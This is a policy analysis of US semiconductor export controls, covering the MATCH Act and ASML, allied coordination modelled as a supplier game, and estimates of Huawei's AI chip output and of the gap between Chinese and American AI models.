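The Dutch lower house had already asked Congress not to pass the bill "in this form", according to ANP's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026). That wording leaves room for a compromise. In June, the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. The government hoped this would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that further restrictions were unnecessary.

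The European Commission objects to how Washington is making the decision. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them on one another, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The June text provides for consultation, including on which machines to restrict, so allies could influence some of the details. But if an ally still disagrees afterward, American controls apply anyway.

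### Where the bill stands

By mid-July, members of Congress were moving to add the MATCH Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026). The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said in early December that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. Negotiators still included the softened version in the text they released on 8 December. By 9 December neither chamber had voted on that text, but the House could do so within days. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington to lobby against it, and The Hague Insider suggested that the Dutch campaign may have come too late.

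The MATCH Act is hard to stop because it is part of the defence act. Congress passes a defence act every year, and members who dislike one provision rarely vote against the whole. President Trump could veto the defence act, and CSIS notes that the MATCH Act conflicts with his effort to keep trade relations with China calm. But when he vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him. If lawmakers remove the MATCH Act from the defence act, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

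### How far Washington can enforce its claim

BIS relies on what a foreign company would lose by disobeying American export rules. A Dutch court would not enforce those rules against ASML, and BIS has no right to inspect ASML's factory in Veldhoven. CSIS expects BIS to enforce the MATCH Act by cutting off access to American technology, and BIS can also impose fines. Large companies usually comply long before BIS takes such steps, as TSMC did over Huawei.

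The best-known penalty under the foreign direct product rule was against Seagate, a hard drive maker run from California. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei. BIS has much less power over a small distributor with no American customers, staff or bank accounts.

The most severe penalty BIS could impose on ASML would be to cut off its supply of American parts and software. Washington is unlikely to do this, because ASML would then have trouble building EUV machines for Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and Nvidia would eventually have trouble getting chips. ASML is still unlikely to defy a clear American rule, because even a partial cut-off or a long dispute would put its far larger business outside China at risk.

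The June text gives BIS another method that depends less on foreign cooperation. BIS could control essential American components and forbid their use in machines for China. Cymer could then supply ASML with a light source only if ASML promised not to put it in a machine for a Chinese factory. Cymer is in California, so American courts could enforce the order. But Gigaphoton makes DUV lasers in Japan, so for this component the method would work properly only if the Japanese government cooperated.

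Servicing is much harder to police than sales, because an engineer can explain a repair in a private message. ASML could withdraw its service teams and block software updates, but it could not stop its former engineers in China from working for a local repair company.

European governments could also try to forbid compliance. An EU law of 1996 bars European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, including those on Iran. But after Washington restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, many large European companies left Iran because their American business was worth more. Deciding whether to obey American restrictions would be harder for companies that also face punishment in China if they comply.

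### The reason to remove American parts

The existing 25 per cent limit gives foreign companies a reason to replace some American parts. In one version of the example machine, American parts are worth $1.5 million, or 30 per cent of the machine's price. If its maker replaced $250,000 worth of them with equally priced Japanese parts, the share would fall to exactly 25 per cent. Japanese companies could then sell the machine to SMIC without an American licence under today's exemptions.

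The June version of the MATCH Act would make such partial changes pointless, since any controlled American content would be enough for the law to apply. To escape it, a company would have to replace every controlled American part and also find chips made without American technology. Hardly any foundry could supply such chips, so companies could not realistically do this for the next few years. ASML would also have to replace light sources that its subsidiary makes in California.

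Over a longer period, foreign companies could have a strong incentive to remove American components from their products. In the late 1990s, another annual defence act put all American commercial satellites and their parts under the rules for weapons exports. A European manufacturer began selling satellites that it said contained no restricted American parts, and China launched several of them. The manufacturer discontinued the satellites after US authorities found that some of the parts were American and restricted. The case shows that removing every American component is hard, but also that a company will spend years trying if the sales are large enough.

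Foreign toolmakers can reduce their exposure to American rules without removing every American part. A company that expects tighter rules can choose a Japanese or German supplier each time it redesigns a machine. The switch would cost little if the new part was just as good, and it would make a later threat to withhold American components less effective. American suppliers of ordinary power supplies, valves and control electronics are most at risk of losing sales, because these parts have good foreign alternatives. The risk is much smaller for suppliers of parts that only one or two companies can make.

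## How allied governments agree on controls

The US government has usually tried to persuade allies to adopt controls under their own laws, because such controls give companies no reason to drop American parts and allies can enforce them with their own customs officers and courts. Persuasion is difficult partly because a supplier country does best when it keeps its sales and the others give up theirs.

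### A game between two suppliers

Suppose two countries make a machine that China needs, and each government must decide whether to restrict exports of it. Restricting costs a country 4 in lost sales. If both restrict, China goes without and each country gains 6 in security. If only one does, China buys from the other, so neither country is safer, and the country that kept selling earns an extra 3 by taking over the other's lost sales (backfill). The units are arbitrary. In each cell below, the first number is country A's result and the second is country B's.

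| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| A sells | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

Both countries would rather both restrict, which gives each of them 2, than both sell, which gives each of them 0. But A does better by selling whatever B does. If B restricts, A gets 3 by selling and 2 by restricting. If B sells, A gets 0 by selling and loses 4 by restricting. The same is true for B, so both sell. Promising to restrict doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

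The result depends on how much backfill is worth. Suppose it is worth only 1, perhaps because the remaining seller's factories are full and it can supply China only by turning other customers away. A country that expects the other to restrict then gets 2 by restricting and 1 by selling, so mutual restraint holds once both governments expect it. But if each expects the other to sell, both sell, because restricting alone leaves a country 4 worse off than selling. A government would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other would restrict before restricting became its better choice.

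Suppose backfill is 3 again, but every country that sells faces a penalty, as it would under the MATCH Act. If the penalty is above 1, a country that sells while the other restricts ends up with less than 2, so mutual restraint becomes stable. But two countries that expect each other to sell will still sell unless the penalty is above 4, because a country that restricts alone loses 4. A penalty of 2 or 3 therefore works only if governments also trust each other to restrict.

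Governments also consider how likely Washington is to enforce a penalty. If a government sees an even chance of enforcement, it will treat a penalty of 6 as 3. The Dutch government has said that if the MATCH Act passes, it will ask Washington not to enforce the law and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*.

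Real governments make this choice every year, which helps them cooperate. Suppose B will stop restricting for good once it catches A selling. A gains 1 this year by selling (3 instead of 2) but loses 2 in every later year. A does better to keep restricting if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. If B takes two years to notice the sales, that threshold rises to 58 per cent. Agreements therefore last longer when members can see what the others are shipping.

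The game doesn't fit EUV machines, because the Netherlands is their only source and could deny them to China by itself. The main issue was how much security denying them would bring. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence on the dangers, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry concluded that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons.

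### CoCom and Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, and any member could block another's request for an exception. This veto largely prevented members from selling listed goods to the bloc, at least openly.

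Companies still evaded CoCom's controls. In 1987 American intelligence discovered that Japan's Toshiba Machine had supplied the Soviet Union with machines for milling submarine propellers. Under pressure from the United States and other allies, Japan made major changes to its export law and set up a centre to support its controls. CoCom's members had less trade to lose than today's suppliers, since they traded little with the Soviet bloc. By contrast, China took about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024.

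CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Any member, including Russia, can block an addition to Wassenaar's control lists under the consensus rule described in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Each government decides for itself which exports to license. Members can usually add items only once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable. The chip industry brings out a new generation in about the same time. Under its founding document, Wassenaar will not be directed against any state or group of states, which rules out a list written for China.

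Some members have responded with an informal approach called "Wassenaar minus one", in which like-minded countries adopt matching controls on items missing from the official lists. This gets around Russia's veto, but any government can decline to take part.

### The 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands

The United States was the first to impose controls, and did so alone, in October 2022. According to CSIS, an American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". In late January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with the United States, but the three governments did not publish its terms. The two allies then each wrote their own rules, which did not name China. Germany was not part of the understanding but later added controls that its officials said were meant to match American ones.

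| Date | Government | New licence requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment missing from the international lists |
| July 2024 | Germany | Equipment for dry etching and wafer inspection, among other items |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Some less advanced DUV lithography machines |
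| September 2024 | Japan | Scanning electron microscopes and technology for the newest kind of transistor |
| January 2025 | Japan | Proposal to add 21 items, including more chipmaking equipment |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Measuring and testing equipment, and software for improving chip production |

In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) calls the 2023 alignment a political success because the three governments imposed joint controls in peacetime, outside the existing regimes, to address a problem specific to China. She attributes the success to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill from cooperating on sanctions against Russia. But she sees the alignment as a single tactical victory, since neither ally ever matched all of the American controls.

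Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that Japanese and Dutch controls had three gaps. The two countries did not stop their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, had no equivalent of the Entity List, and did not restrict goods on the basis that Chinese toolmakers would use them. Japan also chose not to apply a presumption of denial, so a Japanese licence requirement could be much milder than the same US requirement.

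These gaps were wide enough to allow the backfill that the House committee later found. The agreement worked better for the machines it listed, because each government could expect the others to restrict them too.

China also had time to prepare. Its imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and Japan's rules took effect toward the end of that period. Most of the equipment came from Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS attributes the increase to stockpiling, though that was probably only part of the reason.

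### What allied law allows

The CSIS study finds that, under the laws in force in March 2025, allied governments could all put chip technology on a control list, but few had anything like Washington's powers over particular buyers, services or goods made abroad. The table shows the law as the study describes it and adds Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

| | Controls beyond the international lists | Lists of restricted buyers | Services and citizens |
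|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | In use since 2023 | None | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Germany | In use, with chipmaking equipment added in 2024 | None | Same EU rules as the Netherlands |
| Japan | In use since 2023 | Buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Possible since August 2024, but not used for advanced chip technology by March 2025 | Mainly people and companies under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, plus a separate law on key industrial technologies |
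| Taiwan | 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China | Includes Huawei and SMIC | None in export law, but other laws restrict work with China |

Article 9 of the European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods lets member states adopt their own extra controls for public security or human rights, but the EU cannot order them to do so. The Netherlands used this power in 2023. The EU also has a common control list that every member must apply, and in September 2025 the European Commission added several kinds of chipmaking equipment to it, including machines for lithography, etching and atomic layer deposition. Countries that had not adopted such controls themselves must now require export licences for those machines too, though they can still approve every application.

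Dutch and German controls apply in principle to all destinations. German officials told CSIS that they would need sanctions to single out one country, and EU sanctions require every member's agreement. This restriction matters less for machines on the control list, because Dutch officials consider the buyer and destination before granting a licence. They can refuse SMIC a listed lithography machine while approving the same model for a factory in Taiwan. If a machine isn't listed, they generally cannot stop it from going to SMIC.

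Allied end-use rules can cover goods that are not on any control list, but they apply mainly to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. The EU has added surveillance technology. The United States has had an end-use rule for advanced chip production since October 2022.

Whether allied governments can restrict the servicing of chipmaking equipment depends on how they interpret their own laws. The United States justified its 2022 rule restricting US persons by arguing that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. EU members can also restrict help with such weapons, but they do not apply these powers to chipmaking. CSIS considers this a political choice. Allied officials told its researchers that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had previously thought required new laws. Even without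 controls on engineers' work, a government can hinder repairs by refusing licences for listed parts, software or technical data.

South Korea and Taiwan use other laws to keep know-how at home. A South Korean company needs government approval to export any of 76 "national core technologies". Taiwan reviews trips to China by people who work on its key technologies, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, and it screens investments in Chinese chip factories. These rules also have gaps. A Taiwanese research institute found in 2024 that engineers in Taiwan had been working remotely for the Chinese company Bitmain, helping it design restricted AI chips without travelling to China.

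No ally has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so companies can sometimes avoid a control by moving production. In 2019, Japan required individual licences for exports to South Korea of certain chemicals that chipmakers there needed. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their subsidiaries in South Korea. A toolmaker would find it harder to move production, but the risk remains for simpler equipment and parts.

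Enforcement also takes staff and money, so a small ally that copied all the American rules would struggle to enforce them. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million for the 2024 financial year, almost twice what Germany planned to spend the following year on BAFA, its export-control agency. BAFA also runs energy subsidy schemes, so the difference in spending on export controls is probably larger. Even BIS was using computer systems from 2006 and 2008 to process licences and investigate violations.

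By late 2026, at least in the Netherlands, unwillingness was a bigger obstacle to agreeing on controls than a lack of legal authority. The Dutch government had used its own powers repeatedly since 2023, but on 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Declarations and talks

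Pax Silica is the broadest attempt so far to bring the chip suppliers together. The United States founded it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates soon joined, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reported that Taiwan attended the launch only as a guest. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that another nine parties signed in June 2026, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) put the number at ten.

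Members say they want to depend less on China, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that the group's declaration is not binding and contains no new chip policies. Signing it therefore does not change the payoffs in the game. If backfill is worth 3, a country that signs still does better by selling.

A declaration can be more useful when governments are willing to restrict but afraid to do so alone. The Dutch government stayed out of Pax Silica until June because it wanted to join with its European partners, and it signed on the same day as the European Commission, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. But Sjoerdsma was in Washington that week mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, so membership did not commit the Netherlands to further controls.

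Congress has also considered the STRIDE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, in *Semiconductor Technology Resilience, Integrity, and Defense Enhancement (STRIDE) Act of 2025*, the bill's stated purpose is to provide for coordination among countries on chip supply chains. Talks can help governments agree on the same list and starting date, which would have reduced the stockpiling of 2023. But without a penalty or a payment, talks do little to change the mind of a government that gains more by selling.

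### Shared information and a new regime

The G7 could be a practical forum for coordinating controls on China, because its members already work together to enforce controls against Russia. They set up a group on export-control enforcement in 2023, and a year later they published joint advice to companies on spotting evasion. One proposal is to extend this work to China and have members tell one another whenever they refuse a licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country can't apply in another without officials there knowing about the refusal.

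In the repeated game, this would help governments notice sooner that a partner is selling. It might also prevent some arguments. In June 2026 ASML denied an American accusation that one of its most advanced machines had reached China, and nobody had published evidence for the claim. Shared shipping and licensing records could have helped settle the matter privately. The G7 is the wrong group for much of this, though, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are not members. The Netherlands is represented only through the EU, which does not process export licences.

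A new regime limited to the few governments whose companies make the important machines, materials and memory could agree on controls without a Russian veto. Its members would share a control list and regularly exchange licensing data. Some supporters also want members to help one another if China retaliates.

A new regime's effectiveness would depend on what the other members could do when one of them wanted to sell. If each government kept the final decision, the regime would mainly improve information and trust, which is enough when backfill is worth 1 but may not be when it is worth 3. A veto like CoCom's would be enough in both cases. But the Netherlands has insisted strongly on deciding its own policy, so it would be unlikely to give other governments a veto over ASML's sales.

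South Korea would have to be a member, because its companies could take over some of the sales that Japanese and Dutch firms gave up. After Japan and the Netherlands announced tighter controls in early 2025, analysis linked to a South Korean trade-security institute suggested that the controls might create opportunities for Korean industry, according to Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers*. When Washington extended its foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment, it offered an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

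### Compensation for uneven losses

The controls burden some allies far more than others. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset these differences if it wants cooperation to last. In Japan, some politicians and business leaders worried in 2023 that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. *The Alliance Tax*, from China Focus, similarly argues that American officials count how many partners have joined but give too little weight to the burden on those partners.

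In the game, paying a country to restrict has the same effect on its choice as fining it for selling. A payment above 1 makes mutual restraint stable, and one above 4 makes restricting the better choice whatever the other country does. But a payment leaves the ally richer instead of poorer, so it has less reason to resent the arrangement or look for ways out of it.

Full compensation would cost about €3 billion a year for ASML alone, if a third of its roughly €9 billion of Chinese sales were profit. Congress is unlikely to send that much to a profitable Dutch firm, especially when American toolmakers have lost Chinese sales without compensation. ASML could probably also replace some of the lost orders with sales elsewhere.

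The United States could spend much less by guaranteeing to compensate an ally only if another supplier kept selling. When backfill is worth 1, a guarantee of more than 4 removes the risk of restricting alone, and if every country then restricts, the United States pays nothing. When backfill is worth 3, the guarantee isn't enough, because a country still gains by selling while the other restricts.

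Washington can also offer lower tariffs or better access to its market. In October 2025, as part of trade deals with the United States, Malaysia and Cambodia agreed to align with American export controls and keep their companies from supplying what the controls stop American companies from selling. Neither country has a chip-equipment maker comparable to ASML, so they gave up much less than the Netherlands would.

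### American chip sales and allied restraint

Allies' complaint about the H200 licences follows earlier doubts about how serious Washington was. Park traces those doubts to the Trump administration's disagreements over the H20.

The complaint is about more than fairness, because American chip sales can reduce what allies gain from restricting machines. If those sales halve the security gain in the game, from 6 to 3, each ally ends up at −1 when both restrict, which is worse than the 0 they would get if both sold. A penalty above 4 would still make them restrict, but would leave them worse off than if neither had. The same is true of an ally that doubts the machines matter much to its security. More intelligence about what China does with its chips may be more useful to such a government than another round of talks.

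American officials can reply that an H200 provides a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make new processors for many years. An ally could reasonably accept this argument if Washington sold only a few chips, but it is harder to accept when BIS has approved hundreds of thousands.

The United States could answer the complaint by promising to refuse licences for the H200 as long as its allies restricted their machines. This would cost Nvidia little for now, since it had stopped shipping the chip to China by November 2026, and would give allies a concession they could easily check.

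## What the controls have done to China's chip and AI industries

An ally asked to give up sales of chipmaking machines will want to know what the existing controls have achieved. The controls could leave China short of computing power without doing much harm to its best AI models. They could also speed up indigenisation, whether or not they reduce China's supply of computing power. The effects on computing power, AI models and indigenisation therefore each need separate evidence.

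### Huawei's output in 2026

The most detailed estimate of Chinese AI chip production comes from a 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The report focuses on Huawei, which Epoch AI credits with about 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips. Epoch AI treats memory as the scarcest input, so it adds up how many processors each source of memory could support.

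| Huawei processor | Source of memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The total is 1.5 million, nearly double the 2025 total of 800,000. The smuggling figures are the least reliable part, because Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million processors in the same year.

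Nvidia's chips are also much faster. To allow for this, Epoch AI expresses both companies' output as a number of Nvidia H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200 (15,832). An Ascend 950 does about half the work of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output then equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million:

$$
\frac{880{,}000}{23{,}000{,}000}\approx 3.8\%
$$

In total processing performance (TPP), that is about 14 billion against 364 billion. At the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its share would be 6 per cent.

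Losing TSMC reduced the speed of Huawei's chips as well as the number it could make. The new Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces. At half an H100 each, the 1.07 million 950s account for about 540,000 of the 880,000 H100 equivalents, which leaves 340,000 for the 910Cs, or 0.8 of an H100 each. TSMC made the silicon in many of the 910Cs, while the 950 depends mainly on SMIC. Huawei cut the area of each of the processor's two main pieces of silicon, or dies, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to improve yields. At the defect density that SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, that change raises the share of good dies from 39 to 57 per cent.

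Software widens the practical gap between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete the training, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei is more competitive at linking chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 processors, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks, although distant processors in such a large system share connections that can become congested.

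### Why the estimates differ

Some estimates count dies and others count finished processors. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. With two dies in each processor, that would be up to 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch AI's figure.

Estimates of China's output also depend on the unit of computing power. David Feith, in a paper published by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1 to 2 per cent of the roughly 6.89 million on the American side. The B300 is especially fast at calculations with very short numbers, where it is almost seven times as fast as an Ascend 950. By that measure, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate are worth about 159,000 B300s, so the two estimates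 are closer than they look.

The largest differences between estimates come from which input each analyst treats as scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* started from SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below, which it estimated at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 57 per cent work, it yields 80 good dies, enough for 40 processors. At that rate, all the Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 27,000 wafers, or two weeks of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if only a fifth of the dies worked, they would need less than six weeks.

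SMIC also makes phone chips, and Huawei's rival Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). But these calculations show so much spare capacity that memory must have been the tighter limit, unless SMIC's advanced factories are far smaller or less productive than outsiders think.

Timing adds further uncertainty to estimates of output. Turning a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip takes about eight months, compared with three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A factory that expands in the summer therefore adds little to that year's output. Epoch AI assumes a five-month delay for memory and treats forecasts of CXMT's capacity as year-end levels. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of the number of processors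 with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

Estimates of Huawei's computing power relative to Nvidia's are much less sensitive to all this than estimates of how many chips Huawei makes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei at 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

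SMIC's accounts leave the effect of the controls unclear. The company reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 90.8 per cent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the AI-related products that its co-chief executive singled out were supporting parts, such as controllers and specialty memory, not AI processors.

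### Output after 2026

The foreign stockpile that helped Huawei through 2025 and 2026 is running out. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2028, by Epoch AI's estimate. The gap has two parts, the amount of usable memory each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| | Nvidia's lead in usable memory | Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte | Combined lead |
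|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

More Chinese memory would help Huawei a great deal, but Nvidia's faster chips would offset much of the gain. The forecast for 2028 is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its chips will have by then.

In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the launch of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The earlier launch does not provide more memory. Huawei also plans to fit more transistors into each chip by stacking layers of logic, but it does not expect to do this in an Ascend before 2030.

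### How much of the shortage the controls caused

The effect of the controls is the difference between what China has and what it would have had without them, which is not the same as Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Chinese companies would have bought Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC. Just a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would have given Chinese customers the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s. Chinese designers together made the equivalent of about 1.1 million, assuming Huawei's 880,000 was 80 per cent of the total.

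The figure of a tenth is uncertain, but the controls would have had little effect on supply only if Chinese companies had wanted very few American chips. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. They may say this partly to win permission to import more, but their companies also pay smugglers' prices and rent chips abroad, which is consistent with a real shortage.

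Beijing caused some of the shortage by keeping out most of the 879,000 AI chips that Washington had approved. If these were all H200s, they had about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in 2026. China also uses smuggled chips and rents computing power abroad, so its total supply has fallen by less than Huawei's output suggests.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

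Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chip output is to Nvidia's. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used benchmark scores to calculate that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity in October, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

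Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly measure the gap between the two countries. The actual gap could be smaller, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, or larger, because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

A three-month gap is much smaller than the difference in chips would suggest. If better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability every six months, a developer with a twenty-fifth of its rival's computing power would be about 28 months behind. A developer three months behind would have about 70 per cent of its rival's computing power. The six-month figure is an assumption, but no plausible value would make a 25-fold shortage of computing power consistent with a three-month delay.

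Part of the explanation is that training one excellent model takes only a small share of a country's computing power. A training run on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s would use about 6 per cent of the processors Huawei made in 2026. A shortage has more effect on how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and benchmark scores don't measure either.

Chinese developers also have other sources of computing power and other ways to save it. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Michael Parekh, 2026) names three American sources behind their progress: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, lets a developer skip some of the costly work of learning what good answers look like. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026),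 an unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese engineers have also become good at getting more from limited hardware, as Tencent did with the H20.

The small gap between US and Chinese models is poor evidence that the controls failed. Much of the training probably took place on Nvidia chips that the controls did not stop, so the result reflects weaknesses in the rules more than what China can do under tighter ones. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have drawn level or gone ahead. The chip controls also aim to limit how widely China can use AI, which is hard to judge from one good model.

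A large gap between American and Chinese AI would not prove that the controls had worked, because American companies had a head start, spend more, and have years of experience training very large models. If the gap grows in 2027, the controls will be only one possible cause, because Beijing has also restricted imports of American chips.

The best test may come from the changes of November 2026, when Washington restricted renting chips and American AI companies tightened access to their models. If Chinese developers fall behind mainly in work that uses the most computing power, such as running large numbers of AI agents, the chip shortage is a likely cause. If they fall behind just as much on small models, which need few chips, the loss of outputs from American models is a better explanation. The effects will take time to appear because developers can still release models they trained before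 the changes.

### What companies say they do in response

The broadest evidence on indigenisation comes from what companies tell investors. *Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2025) uses about 364,000 transcripts of earnings calls from around the world, another 220,000 transcripts from companies listed in mainland China, and about 200,000 analyst reports. Most of these documents date from 2008 to 2025.

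They used language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.3, to turn this text into data. The models first picked out documents that discussed tariffs, sanctions, export controls or similar policies. They then answered about 55 questions on each document, including which government had acted, which country it had targeted and how the company had responded. A company scored 1 if it reported more research because of the policy, −1 if it reported less, and 0 if it reported both or neither.

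The company had to name the policy as the cause. For example, a Chinese toolmaker would count if it said it was hiring researchers because it could no longer buy American parts, but not if it merely hired them in the same quarter.

Companies affected by tariffs mostly reported price changes, while those affected by export controls were more likely to report extra research and investment. Almost all of that increase came from companies in the targeted countries. In September 2023, for example, the Chinese electronics company Rigol Technologies told investors that foreign restrictions made more research necessary.

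In a March 2026 version of the study, Clayton and colleagues analyzed 1,937 observations, allowing for differences between industries and over time. Chinese companies subject to a control were about 33 percentage points more likely to report increased research than those that weren't. For companies elsewhere, the difference was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Targeted companies outside China did not increase their research as Chinese companies did. This suggests that something about China strengthens the response to export controls, perhaps state money or a home market large enough to repay the research. The difference could also reflect the kinds of goods that Washington withholds from China.

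The study records what Chinese executives say, not what they spend, and they have reasons to talk about self-reliance because Beijing rewards it. In *Discussion of "Geoeconomic Pressure"*, Iacoviello (2026) points out that yes-or-no answers hide the size of a change, so a company that raises its research budget by 1 per cent counts the same as one that doubles it. He also noticed that Llama seemed to miss cuts in investment, which could make the average response look too positive. However, the study's measure of export controls rises around the same events as an independent index based on newspapers.

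Another problem is that only a quarter of the 100 Chinese companies that the researchers matched to American control lists ever mentioned being affected by export controls, though that was still 3.7 times the rate for other Chinese companies. The study is good evidence that many targeted companies attribute new research to the controls, but it can't show how much research the controls added or whether that research produced usable replacements.

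### Whether Beijing would have done it anyway

The main counterargument is that Beijing's push for self-reliance dates from 2014, so its subsidies and targets would have led to more research whatever Washington did. China's state-run *Global Times* has supported both sides of this argument. On 13 November 2026, its report on SMIC quoted industry observers who said that domestic substitution was irreversible whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls. Five days later, in the newspaper's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) wrote that tighter American controls were accelerating self-sufficiency. Both claims suit Beijing because they imply that the controls are futile.

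State funding and the export controls may both have helped China's chip industry. Before the controls, the state could fund Chinese chips and chipmaking machines, but it had trouble persuading companies to buy them while better foreign ones were on sale. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state's resources, and so more willing to follow its priorities. By this account, the controls created many of the customers for the products Beijing was funding.

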